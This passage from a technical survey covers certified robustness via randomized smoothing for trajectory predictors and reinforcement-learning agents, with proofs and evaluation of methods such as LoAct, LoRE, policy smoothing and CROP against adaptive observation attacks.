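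With 50 samples, an untrimmed average is certain to stay inside only if all 50 outputs do, and the probability of that is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Trimming 15% from each end raises the guaranteed probability to 94%, and trimming 20% raises it to 99%. If less than about 14% is trimmed from each end in this example, the guaranteed probability is lower than the 90% for a single noisy run of the base model.

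An advantage of this approach is that its guarantee covers the trimmed average of 50 samples that a deployed system computes. The interval from percentile smoothing applies to the exact median, which a small sample only approximates. But the probability applies to each output separately. If six numbers describe the camera's position and orientation, and each has a 95% guaranteed probability of being acceptable, the guaranteed probability that all six are acceptable is only 70%.

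### Predicting where people will walk

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, applied both averaging and medians to models that forecast pedestrians' paths. The models take a person's last nine positions and predict the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds. Averaging needs bounded outputs, and predicted positions have no natural limits, so they clipped later predictions to the range of the predictions made on the training data. Medians need no clipping and gave considerably smaller certified regions than averaging did.

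They certified an input radius of 0.1 metres. The radius covers all nine positions together, so an attacker who shifts them all equally can move each by at most 3.3 centimetres. The table shows the average error in the final position and the share of examples in which the predicted path collides with a neighbour's actual path. The certified versions take the worst case within the intervals.

| Smoothed model | Final error | Certified final error | Collisions | Certified collisions |
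|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly, raising EqMotion's error from 1.12 to 1.14 metres. The intervals are too wide to steer a robot through a crowd, since they could not rule out a collision in about half of the examples. They also cover only attacks on one person's recorded positions. When the researchers added noise to everyone in the scene, the distance from EqMotion's final prediction to the edge of its certified region grew from 0.99 to 1.21 metres.

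Heavier noise narrows the intervals, because ε/σ falls and the relevant percentiles move closer to the median. It also makes the forecasts less accurate. With enough noise, the model would predict nearly the same path for everyone regardless of how they moved, so its forecasts would be very robust but useless.

The published intervals are not quite guarantees, because the pseudocode in the 2024 version takes percentiles directly from 100 samples without allowing for sampling error. Each of a forecast's 48 limits therefore has a roughly even chance of being too tight. Using the smallest and largest of the 100 samples instead would make all 48 limits hold simultaneously with more than 99.9% confidence, even at the lowest noise level in the experiments (σ = 0.08). The certified regions would then be larger than those in the table. Using 100 samples keeps the method fast, at less than 0.1 seconds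 per forecast on one RTX 3090 graphics card.

### Forecasts with several modes

Many trajectory models output several possible paths, or modes. Taking the median works badly when the modes pass on opposite sides of an obstacle. If 45% of the noisy forecasts pass to the left of a pillar, 45% pass to the right and 10% stop in front of it, the median sideways position is directly in front of the pillar.

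In their 2024 version, Bahari and colleagues ran a model with 20 modes and kept the mode closest to the path the person took. This reduced the final error to 0.39 metres, but a deployed system does not have the true path. The 2025 version computes intervals for every mode and uses the true path only to choose which mode to score. A deployed system could use these intervals if the model always lists its modes in the same order. If "turn left" is the first mode in one noisy copy and the second in another, the intervals widen for the same reason as with mismatched boxes.

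Clustered smoothing groups the noisy predictions by similarity instead of by order. Figueiredo and colleagues use the Gaussian bound to limit how much an attack can change each cluster's share of the predictions, and how much it can reduce the share inside the cluster's certified region. A binomial calculation like the one for trimmed averages then gives the probability that the cluster's trimmed average stays in its region. The final guarantee is the sum of these probabilities, each weighted by the chance that the method returns that cluster.

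Bounding every cluster separately makes the guarantee pessimistic. Suppose two clusters hold 60% and 40% of the predictions, and their regions contain 57% and 38%, or 95% in total. After an attack of length 0.5σ, the two regions together must still contain at least 87% of the predictions. The separate bounds guarantee only 37% for the first region and 21% for the second, or 58% in total, although no single attack could reduce both regions that far. Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that additional clusters can weaken the bound, and suggest future research on less conservative bounds.

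The certificate also holds only if the cluster boundaries are the same for the clean and the attacked input. If a system draws new boundaries for each input, the certificate does not guarantee that its output would have been similar without the attack.

In the driving experiment, a car had to decide whether to cross the path of an oncoming vehicle. It went ahead if the model gave a probability above 95% that the other driver would wait. Across 200 recorded situations, both vehicles would have gone in 2.5% of cases with clustered smoothing, 16.5% with trimmed averaging, and 7.5% with the plain averaging of *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi and co-authors, 2025). Averaging often made the model overconfident about what the other driver would do. But part of the improvement from clustered smoothing comes from greater caution, and a car that never went ahead would score perfectly on this measure.

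The 27% improvement reported for clustered smoothing comes from a different comparison, of average distance from the base model's noisy predictions. This distance was 3.80 for clustered smoothing, 5.18 for trimmed averaging and 4.70 for plain averaging. The abstract calls it distance to the ground truth, but the experiment did not use the recorded paths as the ground truth. The improvement is therefore in how closely the smoothed outputs match the base model's forecasts, whether or not those forecasts are accurate.

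In one quadrotor simulation described by Figueiredo and colleagues, 36 of 100 flights crashed without smoothing, 41 with trimmed averaging and 10 with clustered smoothing. Clustered smoothing therefore led to about three-quarters fewer crashes than trimmed averaging, a smaller reduction than the 90% in the abstract. The certificate covers the controller's output at a single time step and does not bound the number of crashes over a whole flight.

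## Certifying each action, and the trajectories left open

An agent may take hundreds of actions in an episode. Even if we certify each one separately, we still need to know what happens at the steps where an attacker can change the action. Wu and colleagues address this in two stages. The first, LoAct, computes how large a perturbation must be to change the agent's action in a given state. The second, LoRE, assumes an attack large enough to change some actions, explores every trajectory that could follow, and reports the lowest return among them.

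Earlier certificates for single steps did not use random noise. As Li and colleagues describe, Lütjens and co-authors (2019) passed a range of possible observations through the Q-network layer by layer to get a lower bound on each action's Q-value. Their agent, CARRL, takes the action with the highest lower bound. Zhang and co-authors (2020) used related verification techniques to certify that the agent's preferred action stays the same. These certificates have no sampling error, but they need access to the network's internals, and CARRL works only for tasks with few input variables.

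### The certified radius of an action

LoAct needs only the Q-network's outputs. For each action, it averages the Q-values that the network gives for many noisy copies of the observation, and the smoothed policy takes the action with the highest average. Let V_min and V_max be the lowest and highest possible Q-values. We rescale the averages so that V_min becomes 0 and V_max becomes 1, and write q₁ for the best action's rescaled average and q₂ for the runner-up's. The action stays the same under any perturbation shorter than

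r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

This is the classifier's formula with rescaled averages in place of class probabilities. The Gaussian bound for scores implies that a perturbation of length ε lowers Φ⁻¹(q₁) and raises Φ⁻¹(q₂) by at most ε/σ each, so the two cannot be equal before ε reaches r. If q₁ = 0.7, q₂ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × (0.524 − 0.253), or about 0.014.

For fixed q₁ and q₂, the radius is proportional to σ, but raising σ also brings q₁ and q₂ closer together, which shrinks the radius. The best σ therefore depends on the game and on how well the network performs under noise.

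### Finding a range for Q-values

Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but a Q-network's outputs have no known limits. Wu and colleagues estimate a lower limit, V_min, and an upper limit, V_max, by letting the agent play and recording its Q-values. An unfamiliar or attacked observation could still produce a value outside this range, so they clip the outputs, replacing any value above V_max with V_max and any value below V_min with V_min.

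Clipping makes the bound valid for any choice of range, because the clipped network cannot produce a value outside that range. The certificate then applies to a policy that averages clipped Q-values, so the agent must clip them in the same way when it plays. The range must also stay fixed, because an attacker could influence it if the agent estimated a new one from each observation.

A poor estimate of V_min or V_max makes the certificate weaker but not wrong. If V_min is 0 and we set V_max twice as high as necessary, the rescaled averages in the example fall from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.35 and 0.30, and the radius halves to 0.007. If the range is too narrow, such as 0 to 10, Q-values of 12 and 11 both become 10, and the agent can no longer rank the two actions.

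Q-values also need a different treatment of sampling error, because the binomial limit used for classifiers works only for yes/no results. Wu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of any bounded quantity. With m samples, it gives a margin of

(V_max − V_min) √(ln(1/α)/2m).

They subtract this margin from the best action's average and add it to the runner-up's. With their settings, m = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the margin is 1.2% of the range, which reduces the radius in the example from 0.014 to 0.010. Since the margin is proportional to the range, setting the range too wide now shrinks the radius more. Doubling the range cuts the radius from 0.010 to less than 0.004, and at slightly more than four times the original range the method can't certify the action.

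A classifier can abstain when the samples are inconclusive, but an agent has to choose an action. LoAct's agent takes the action with the highest average whether or not the certificate succeeds.

### Averages or votes

Averaging Q-values gives a small radius whenever the top two are close, even if the same action ranks first in every noisy copy. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids this by counting votes. It certifies an agent's action from the share of noisy copies in which that action ranks first. This share always lies between 0 and 1, so there is no range to estimate.

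Averaging Q-values, as LoAct does, can certify a much smaller radius than taking a vote over actions. If the rescaled Q-values are exactly 0.7 and 0.6 in all 10,000 noisy copies, LoAct certifies a radius of 0.010, while a unanimous vote at the same α gives about 3.4σ, or 0.34. But a vote doesn't account for how much better or worse an action is. An action that is slightly better in 60% of the noisy copies and disastrous in the other 40% wins the vote, whereas an average would reject it.

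Votes also need fewer samples. With 100 samples, Hoeffding's margin is 12% of the range, so LoAct can certify an action only if the runner-up trails by more than 24% of the range. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) compared the two approaches with 100 samples on the Atari games Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. Its own agents, which use votes, had certified radii between 0.05 and 0.11. Of three agents that used averages, two had a radius of zero in every game, and the third had radii of 0.06 to 0.07 in Pong and Freeway and zero in RoadRunner. Differences in training may explain some of the gap, since the two groups used different networks.

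*Breaking the Barrier* describes 10,000 samples per state as impractical, and the running times support this. Wu and colleagues needed 2 to 9 seconds to run the network 10,000 times, and 2.5 to 12.5 hours to certify ten episodes of 500 steps. An agent that needs that many samples to choose each action can't play an Atari game at normal speed.

Smoothing can also make an agent too unreliable to use. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trains agents to find routes to their goals when an attacker can alter their observations. Smoothing the trained policies with σ = 0.10 reduced their success rate without an attack to about 65%. The paper therefore recommends deploying the unsmoothed policies, which have no certificate, and reports certified radii only as a check on how smooth training made the policies.

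### Following every action an attacker could force

In a deterministic environment, the action certificates already guarantee the return when ε is smaller than the radius at every step. For larger attacks, LoRE first computes a radius for each lower-ranked action by replacing q₂ with that action's average. An attack smaller than the third-ranked action's radius, for example, can only make the agent take its first- or second-ranked action.

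A game with two moves shows how the search works. At each move the agent goes left or right, and without an attack it always chooses left. The radius is 0.03 at the first move. At the second move, it is 0.01 if the agent went left first and 0.05 if it went right.

| Moves | Smallest ε that makes them possible | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 | 5 |
| Left, right | 0.01 | 4 |
| Right, left | 0.03 | 3 |
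| Right, right | 0.05 | 1 |

LoRE starts at ε = 0 and follows the agent's preferred moves to a return of 5. On the way, it adds the moves the agent didn't take to a priority queue, a list ordered by the ε each move requires. The queue now contains "right" at the second move, which requires ε = 0.01, and "right" at the first move, which requires ε = 0.03.

The search takes the queue entry that requires the smallest perturbation, plays it, and gets a return of 4. The return is therefore at least 5 for ε below 0.01 and at least 4 from 0.01 up to the next entry, at 0.03. Playing that entry leads to a new state. Going right again would require a perturbation of 0.05, so the search adds this move to the queue and for now follows only "left", for a return of 3. The last entry gives a return of 1.

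The attacker can use the full ε at every step, so the ε needed to force a path is the largest radius along it, not the sum of the radii. If the radius after going right had been 0.02 instead of 0.05, an attacker able to force the first "right" could also have forced the second, and the floor would have dropped from 4 to 1 at ε = 0.03.

With the queue, the search does not need to try every value of ε, because the floor can change only when a new move becomes possible. Even then, the floor may stay the same. If "left, right" had a return of 6, the floor would have remained 5 until ε reached 0.03, although an action certificate for the whole episode would still have failed at 0.01.

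The tree contains every action that the attacker could force in every state it could reach, so the floor holds however the attacker chooses among those actions, even if it chooses adaptively.

### The cost of a complete search

If the attacker can force either of two actions at every step, the number of paths doubles each step, reaching 1,024 after 10 steps and about 10⁶⁰ after 200. The search finishes only if most actions are certified at the given ε, or if it can discard most branches.

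When no reward is negative, LoRE abandons a branch once its accumulated reward reaches the lowest return found so far, because continuing cannot produce a lower one. Wu and colleagues met this condition in one of their Atari games by scoring a lost point as zero. They also reuse results for states the search has already visited. For Pong, they suggest treating the steps in which the ball flies between the paddles as one step. They also suggest running ordinary attacks first, since a low return found early lets the search discard more branches.

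Discarding branches works best when rewards are rare. In CartPole, the agent earns a point for every step the pole stays up, so the search must follow most branches nearly to the end before it can drop them. Wu and colleagues limited the search to 10 steps in CartPole and in Highway, a driving simulation, and to 200 steps in the Atari games. A full episode of CartPole can last 200 steps, so a lower bound on reward over the first 10 is weak evidence that the agent can keep the pole balanced. Even with these limits, some searches took four or five days.

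This computation lets LoRE avoid the factor of √H that comes from converting a per-step cap into a total budget. For 200 steps, that factor is about 14.

### A known start and no randomness

LoRE assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. It doesn't need to know the environment's rules, but it must be able to return to an earlier state and try a different action, as a simulator allows. If chance affected the next state, the tree would also need a branch for every possible next state, and the floor would reflect the worst luck combined with the worst attack. Wu and colleagues used a version of the Atari games in which a number chosen at the start of the episode fixes all the randomness.

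Kumar and colleagues avoided this setting because, in a deterministic game, an agent could defeat any attack on its observations by memorising a winning sequence of actions and ignoring what it sees. They used a version of the Atari games with "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the agent's new choice. A fixed sequence then no longer wins reliably, so the agent has to use its observations.

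The objection is serious for anyone who wants the most robust agent for a single known start, since memorisation would give a higher floor than any smoothed policy that loses reward under attack. It matters less when measuring a policy that must work from many starts, but each search covers only one start. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of starts have a floor above some value would require 59 searches from randomly drawn starts, all of them successful. At several hours or days per search, this would take a lot of computation, and the claim would still apply only to deterministic environments.

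### Sampling error across the tree

Every radius in the tree is estimated from a sample, and a single overestimate could cause the tree to omit a path with a lower return. Wu and colleagues draw fresh noise in each state and calculate that the whole certificate holds with probability at least (1 − α)^N, where N is the largest number of explored states in which the attacker could act.

With α = 0.05, this probability drops below one half at 14 states. For a single path of 200 states it is about 0.004%, before counting the extra branches or the separate confidence limit needed for each action. Wu and colleagues reply that N is small because attackers can usually perturb only a few steps, but their threat model lets the attacker perturb every observation, and the search allows for this. The published floors therefore have a meaningful confidence level only if the number of attackable states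 is very small.

The floors may well still be correct, because Hoeffding's inequality covers even the most variable Q-values possible. If the Q-values for noisy copies have a standard deviation of 10% of the range, the average of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.1% of the range. The margin of 1.2% is twelve times as large, so errors would be extremely rare.

A correction for multiple tests, like the one for segmentation, would restore the formal guarantee with only a small increase in the margin. It requires setting a maximum number of states in advance and dividing α by it. The margin rises from 1.2% of the range to 2.0% for 200 states and 2.9% for a million. Dividing α by the number of actions as well increases the margin slightly more.

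The calculation also leaves out sampling error when the agent acts. As with a smoothed classifier, an attack just inside the radius can produce a near-tie, but this agent never abstains, so it may pick the wrong action by chance. With 10,000 samples, this matters only for attacks very close to the radius. An agent that used 100 samples to save time would be much more vulnerable to this error.

### Results in four environments

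Wu and colleagues applied both methods to Q-networks trained in different ways. On Pong and Freeway they compared six methods:

- StdTrain is ordinary training.
- GaussAug adds a little Gaussian noise to the training observations.
- AdvTrain attacks half of the training observations.
- SA-MDP, from Zhang and co-authors, adds a penalty to the training objective when a perturbation could change the preferred action. One version (PGD) searches for such perturbations with a gradient-based attack, and the other (CVX) uses a bound from convex relaxation.
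- RadialRL trains the network to reduce an upper bound on its loss under attack.

On CartPole and Highway, they added CARRL, NoisyNet, which puts noise on the network's weights, and GradDQN, another form of adversarial training.

| Environment | Largest action radii | Highest floors from LoRE |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | RadialRL for σ up to 1.0 | RadialRL |
| Pong | SA-MDP (CVX) | SA-MDP (CVX), for small ε only |
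| CartPole | CARRL as σ grows | CARRL or RadialRL, depending on σ |
| Highway | CARRL at small σ, SA-MDP (PGD) over a wide range of σ | CARRL at small σ, RadialRL at large σ |

No method was best everywhere, but training against worst-case perturbations generally helped more than training with random noise. In the game Freeway, raising σ hardly increased the radii of StdTrain, GaussAug and AdvTrain. RadialRL's radius reached 1.6 at σ = 1.0 and then declined, while both versions of SA-MDP exceeded 2.0 at σ = 4.0. A perturbation of length 2.0 spread evenly over a 210 × 160 pixel colour frame would change each value by about 1.6 grey levels.

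These radii may depend more on Freeway than on the networks. With pixel values between 0 and 1, noise of σ = 4.0 makes a single frame unrecognisable, yet RadialRL and SA-MDP scored as well as they did without noise. One possible explanation is that averaging over 10,000 noisy copies can recover some information about the frame. Another is that walking straight ahead is a fairly good strategy in Freeway, and an attacker has little chance to change the actions of a policy that nearly always does so.

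A larger radius also didn't guarantee a higher floor. For RadialRL at ε = 1.2, LoRE certified a return of at least 2 with σ = 0.75 but only 1 with σ = 1.0. At ε = 1.5, the floor was 1 with σ = 1.5 and 0 with σ = 4.0. For very weak attacks, little noise was best. At ε = 0.001, SA-MDP (CVX) had a floor of 3 with σ = 0.005 but only 1 with much heavier noise.

Pong was much harder. Most methods worked best with σ between 0.01 and 0.03, and LoRE gave lower bounds on reward above zero only when both the noise and ε were small. The action radii rose and fell with the ball's position in a cycle of about 80 frames, one for each point played.

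The cycle arises because LoAct uses Q-values, which differ widely between actions when a wrong move would lose a point and hardly at all when the ball is out of play. In LoRE, every step with a small radius adds branches to the tree, even when a different action would do no harm, because the search can't identify these steps in advance. This probably contributes to LoRE's poor results in Pong.

Wu and colleagues tested how tight the floors were by attacking the smoothed policies with ten steps of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the observation in the most harmful direction while staying within ε. The attacked return never fell below the floor, and the two were equal over a wide range of ε, so neither a better attack nor a better proof could change those results for that start. Some of this agreement is trivial, because at very small ε no action changes and both numbers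 equal the ordinary return. But SA-MDP's floors in Freeway were also fairly tight under strong attacks. In Highway, RadialRL and CARRL had clear gaps at large σ, so either the attack was too weak or the search allowed for actions that no real perturbation could force.

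## Why an adaptive attacker needs a new proof, and how policy smoothing supplies it

LoRE handles adaptive attackers by following every action they could force, which restricts it to short episodes in deterministic environments. Policy smoothing, by Kumar and colleagues, needs no search. It applies the Gaussian bound once, to the return of the whole episode, so the environment can be stochastic and an attack may change some of the actions. The proof for classifiers does not justify this step, because the attacker acts many times in an episode and, before each turn, can use the agent's behaviour to learn something about the noise drawn so far.

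### One noisy copy of each observation

At every step, the smoothed policy adds Gaussian noise to the observation and runs the base policy once on the result:

smoothed policy(o_t) = π(o_t + w_t), where w_t ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here π is the base policy, o_t is the observation at step t, and w_t is a fresh noise sample. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ_t, the base policy receives o_t + δ_t + w_t. LoAct's agent averages over thousands of noisy copies of the observation before it acts. The policy-smoothing agent uses only one, so it is about as fast as the base policy, but it has to play well without averaging to cancel the noise.

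Many agents base each decision on several recent frames. In the Atari experiments of Kumar and colleagues, the agent uses four, so each frame influences four decisions. The agent adds noise to each frame only once, when the frame arrives, and reuses the noisy version in later steps. The attacker can alter each frame only once and cannot access the agent's memory.

Drawing new noise for a stored frame would weaken the guarantee, because the agent would observe the same perturbation through four independent noise samples. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives the general rule for a model that looks at one input k times, with noise σ₁, …, σ_k. Together, these looks are equivalent to a single look with noise σ, where 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k². Four looks with equal noise count as one look with half the noise. The rule holds even if the model uses the results of earlier looks to decide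 how to process later ones.

### What the first action gives away

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step episode in which the true observations are fixed. The attacker cannot see the first noise sample directly, but the agent's first action depends on it, and the attacker watches that action before choosing the second perturbation.

For example, suppose each observation is a single reading whose true value is 0, and σ = 1. The agent goes right if the first noisy reading is positive and left if it is negative. After going right, it wins if the second noisy reading is below 1.28. After going left, it wins if the second noisy reading is above −1.28. Without an attack, it wins 90% of the time either way.

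Suppose the attacker has a total budget of B = 1. An attacker who must choose both perturbations in advance doesn't know which way the agent will go, and a positive second perturbation hurts the agent if it went right but helps it if it went left. The best fixed choice lowers the win rate to 76% by adding about 0.45 to the first reading, which makes "right" more likely, and 0.89 to the second. An adaptive attacker lowers the win rate to 61% by leaving the first reading alone, then adding 1 to the second if the agent went right and subtracting 1 if it went left.

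The classifier's proof assumes that the attack shifts every noisy input by the same amount. Here, the attack shifts inputs up if the first reading is positive and down otherwise, so the attacked readings are not a shifted copy of the clean ones. The Neyman-Pearson lemma still identifies the worst-case event, because it applies to any two distributions. But in this example that event consists of two separate pieces, one for each first action, rather than a half-space. Over hundreds of steps it could have a very complicated shape, and Kumar and colleagues note that its probability under attack may be difficult to calculate.

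The example also suggests that the classifier's formula, with B in place of ε, may still hold against an adaptive attacker. The formula gives Φ(1.28 − 1), which is 61%. The adaptive attacker did more damage than any fixed one but stayed within this bound.

### Two systems that take turns

To prove that this always holds, Kumar and colleagues describe an episode as an exchange between two systems. The first contains the environment and the agent's base policy, and at each step it produces a token that records the current state, the observation and the previous action. The second contains the attacker and the smoothing noise. The attacker reads the token and chooses δ_t. The system then draws the noise w_t independently and returns only the offset u_t = δ_t + w_t.

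The next token may depend in any way on all the earlier tokens and offsets. Most work on reinforcement learning makes the Markov assumption, that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The proof doesn't use this assumption, so it covers agents with memory and environments they can only partly observe.

The attacker in this model may know the policy and the environment completely, and it sees every state and every earlier offset. Since it knows its own perturbations, it can also work out all the earlier noise from those offsets. However, the total length of its perturbations must stay within B in every episode, not just on average, and the attacker must choose δ_t before the agent draws w_t.

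The second restriction matters in practice because an attacker who could predict the agent's random numbers might do more damage than the bound allows. Suppose a one-step agent wins if its noisy reading is within 1.645σ of the true value, which happens 90% of the time. For B = σ, the lower bound on its win rate under attack is 61%. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can push each reading further from the true value, which reduces the win rate to 48%. An agent that relies on the certificate therefore needs noise that an attacker can't predict.

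### The proof

Let X be the complete record of tokens and offsets in an episode without an attack, and Y the record with one. The event to certify can be any yes/no property of the record, such as having a return of at least 10. It has probability at least p under X, and we want a lower bound on its probability under Y. The proof replaces the attacker with successively simpler ones and shows that the worst case is at least as bad after each replacement.

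The proof only needs to consider deterministic attackers, because for any attacker that chooses perturbations partly by chance, there is a deterministic one that is at least as harmful. Suppose that at some step the attacker tosses a coin to choose between a perturbation that leaves the agent a 70% chance of success and one that leaves it 60%. The agent's chance is then 65% on average, so the attacker does better by always choosing the second perturbation. The same argument works at every step, so from here on we assume that the record up to step t determines δ_t.

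**Comparing the two distributions.** The attacker influences the game only through the offsets. Given the same earlier tokens and offsets, the next token therefore has the same probabilities with and without an attack. These probabilities cancel in the ratio of Y to X, and with them everything about the environment and the policy. Only the Gaussian densities remain:

μ_Y/μ_X = exp(Σ (2δ_tᵀu_t − ‖δ_t‖²) / 2σ²).

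As with classifiers, the worst-case event consists of the records with the lowest ratio.

**Spending the whole budget.** Suppose the attacker reaches the last step with some budget left. Everything except the last noise sample is then fixed, and the worst-case event is a half-space on the side away from the last perturbation. A longer perturbation moves the noisy observation further from this half-space and makes the event less likely. We can therefore assume that the squared lengths of the perturbations always add up to B². The worst-case event is then that Σ δ_tᵀu_t is below some constant.

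**Merging the last two perturbations.** Suppose B = 1 and the attacker's perturbation at the first of two steps has length 0.6. The last perturbation must then have length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, whatever the first noise sample is. Its direction can still depend on that sample. For instance, it could be +0.8 if the agent goes right and −0.8 if it goes left.

But Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the direction of the last perturbation does not affect the probability of the worst-case event. The proof can therefore rotate it to always point along the first coordinate, so that neither its length nor its direction depends on the previous step's noise. Together, the last two offsets are then an ordinary Gaussian with a fixed shift of length √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, as in the classifier's proof. Only the length of this shift matters, so an attacker who adds a perturbation of length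 1 at the first of the two steps and nothing at the second has the same worst case.

**Repeating the merge.** In a longer episode, the last perturbation is now zero, and the proof can merge the two before it in the same way. After enough merges, the attacker adds B to the first coordinate of the first observation and then does nothing. X and Y now differ only in the distribution of a single number, which has standard deviation σ and a mean of 0 or B. The worst-case event is that this number is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Under attack, the original event therefore has probability at least

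Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

By the mirror-image argument, an event with probability at most p has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + B/σ) under attack. No attacker can do more damage than this one-coordinate attacker, a result Kumar and colleagues call the adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma. *CAMP in the Odyssey* still relies on this lemma for its certificates.

A shorter calculation explains why adapting doesn't let the attacker beat the formula. Take an episode without an attack, and at each step work out the δ_t that the attacker would have chosen. Given the past, each term δ_tᵀu_t is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ²‖δ_t‖². The attacker can decide during the episode how much variance each step contributes, but the total is always σ²B². A sum of this kind is exactly normal. Under attack it has the same variance and a mean of B², which is B/σ standard deviations higher. The worst-case event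 therefore always comes down to comparing two normal distributions that far apart. (If the attacker could leave part of its budget unspent, the total variance would depend on the noise and the sum might not be normal, so the proof has to deal with unused budget first.)

### The same theorem in data privacy

Researchers in differential privacy face nearly the same problem. An analyst asks questions about a database, and a curator adds noise to each answer to hide whether a particular person's data is included. The analyst may use earlier answers to choose later questions, just as the attacker uses earlier actions to choose later perturbations.

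*Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) uses a number μ to measure how much an answer reveals about one person. Telling whether the answer was computed with or without that person's data must be at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ. The paper proves that if the squares of the μ values never add up to more than μ₀², the whole series of answers satisfies the same guarantee with μ₀ in place of μ, even if the analyst chooses each μ after seeing the earlier answers.

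This applies directly to reinforcement learning. The question "Is this person in the database?" becomes "Is the attack taking place?" A perturbation δ_t under noise σ has μ = ‖δ_t‖/σ. Over an episode, μ₀ is B/σ, which again gives the bound of Kumar and colleagues.

The privacy proof instead starts with one noisy number whose mean is either 0 or μ₀, and shows how to generate from it a complete series of answers with the right probabilities. The series therefore cannot contain more information about the mean than that number does. Two separate arguments now support the formula, which is reassuring because the result depends on several delicate steps.

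*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of adaptivity. If the μ of each step is fixed in advance and only the questions depend on the history, the root-sum-of-squares rule applies directly. If the μ values can also depend on the history, the curator needs a filter, which tracks the total and stops the exchange before the total exceeds the budget. An agent under attack has no filter, so the certificate assumes that something else, such as limited access to the camera, keeps the attacker within B.

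### A game that reaches the bound

Kumar and colleagues show that nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions, by constructing a one-step game in which an attack lowers the expected reward to exactly the value the formula gives. The agent takes action 1, which earns the full reward, if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is at most σΦ⁻¹(p) above the true value. Otherwise it takes action 2, which earns nothing. Without an attack, the agent earns the reward with probability p. If the attacker adds B to the first coordinate, the probability becomes exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

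We can extend the game to have a range of returns that decrease as the first coordinate of the noisy observation increases. The same attack then reaches the bound for every threshold at once, so bounds on the mean return that combine these thresholds are tight in the same sense.

The one-coordinate attack is the worst case over all games and policies with a given p. As Kumar and colleagues point out, it is not necessarily a good attack on any particular game. In Pong it would change only the top left pixel of the first frame, which is unlikely to make the agent lose a point.

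The gap can be large for an agent that ignores its observations. No attack on those observations can affect it, but if it wins 90% of the time by luck, the certificate for B = σ still guarantees only 61%. The formula uses only p, B and σ, so it gives the same guarantee to an agent that wins as often but depends entirely on one fragile reading. A better guarantee for a particular game has to use more information, for example that a mistake in one round has little effect on later rounds, and it holds only if that information is correct.

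### Fixed perturbations in CROP

Wu and colleagues analyse the same single-sample policy in the part of CROP that they call global smoothing. They join the perturbations from all H steps into one long vector, of length at most ε√H, and treat the return as a function of this vector plus noise. They conclude that the p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least the clean percentile of order

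p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

For ε = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and 500-step episodes, the median return under attack is at least the 13th percentile of clean returns.

The proof treats the long vector as fixed while the noise varies around it, so as written it covers only attackers who choose every perturbation before the episode starts. Even an ordinary attack that computes a harmful perturbation for each frame as it appears is adaptive, because earlier noise affected the actions that led to that frame, so the proof doesn't cover it. When Wu and colleagues tested their lower bounds with an attack of this kind, the returns stayed above them, although the theorem didn't guarantee this.

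The stated reason for the restriction is that the method must know the noise at each step in advance to generate its sample episodes. But policy smoothing computes its certificates from the same kind of sample episodes, played without an attacker. The restriction therefore comes from the proof, and the adaptive theorem removes it.

The following derivation combines the two papers and is not a result that either claims. Take any return y below CROP's floor. By the definition of the floor, a clean episode has a return of at most y with probability no greater than p′. An attacker who adds at most ε at each step has a total budget of at most B = ε√H, however it adapts. The upper version of the adaptive bound then limits the probability of such a low return under attack to

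Φ(Φ⁻¹(p′) + ε√H/σ) = p.

The p-th percentile under attack is therefore at least y. This holds for every y below the floor, so the percentile is at least the floor. CROP's percentile bound holds against adaptive attackers with no change to the formula, so the published floors remain valid.

The adaptive theorem also improves CROP's bound on the mean return. Wu and colleagues subtract √(2/π) × ε√H/σ, or about 0.8ε√H/σ, times the range of possible returns. Under the adaptive theorem, the probability of reaching any given threshold falls by at most 0.4ε√H/σ, because the normal curve is never higher than about 0.4. Adding this up over all thresholds gives a maximum loss of 0.4ε√H/σ times the range. If ε√H is half of σ, the certified loss falls from 40% of the range to 20%, and the guarantee also covers adaptive attackers.

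The argument extends to other summaries of the return. Li and colleagues define their risk-sensitive certificate by minimising over sequences of perturbations δ₁, …, δ_T. Their risk-adjusted score depends on the average of exp(βR), which falls as the return R rises. The adaptive theorem limits how much more likely an attack can make each low return, so it also limits how much this average can grow. This gives a lower bound on the risk-adjusted score against adaptive attackers with a total ℓ2 budget, without a separate proof.

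### Why an averaged policy leaks no noise

The action certificates of Wu and colleagues don't depend on the adaptive theorem. LoAct's ideal policy averages the Q-values over all possible noise, which gives each action a fixed value in each state. The policy always takes the same action for the same observation, so its actions can't reveal which noise it drew. An attacker can still adapt to the state of the game, but the certified radius at a state covers every perturbation up to that length, however the attacker chose it.

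A real agent can average over only a finite sample of noise vectors, so when two actions are nearly tied, its choice reveals a little about the noise. That information doesn't help the attacker later if the agent draws new samples at every step. Reusing one set of noise vectors for the whole episode would save time but make the agent more vulnerable, because an attacker who worked out the set could look for a perturbation that changes the average over those vectors, even if it hardly changes the average over all possible noise.

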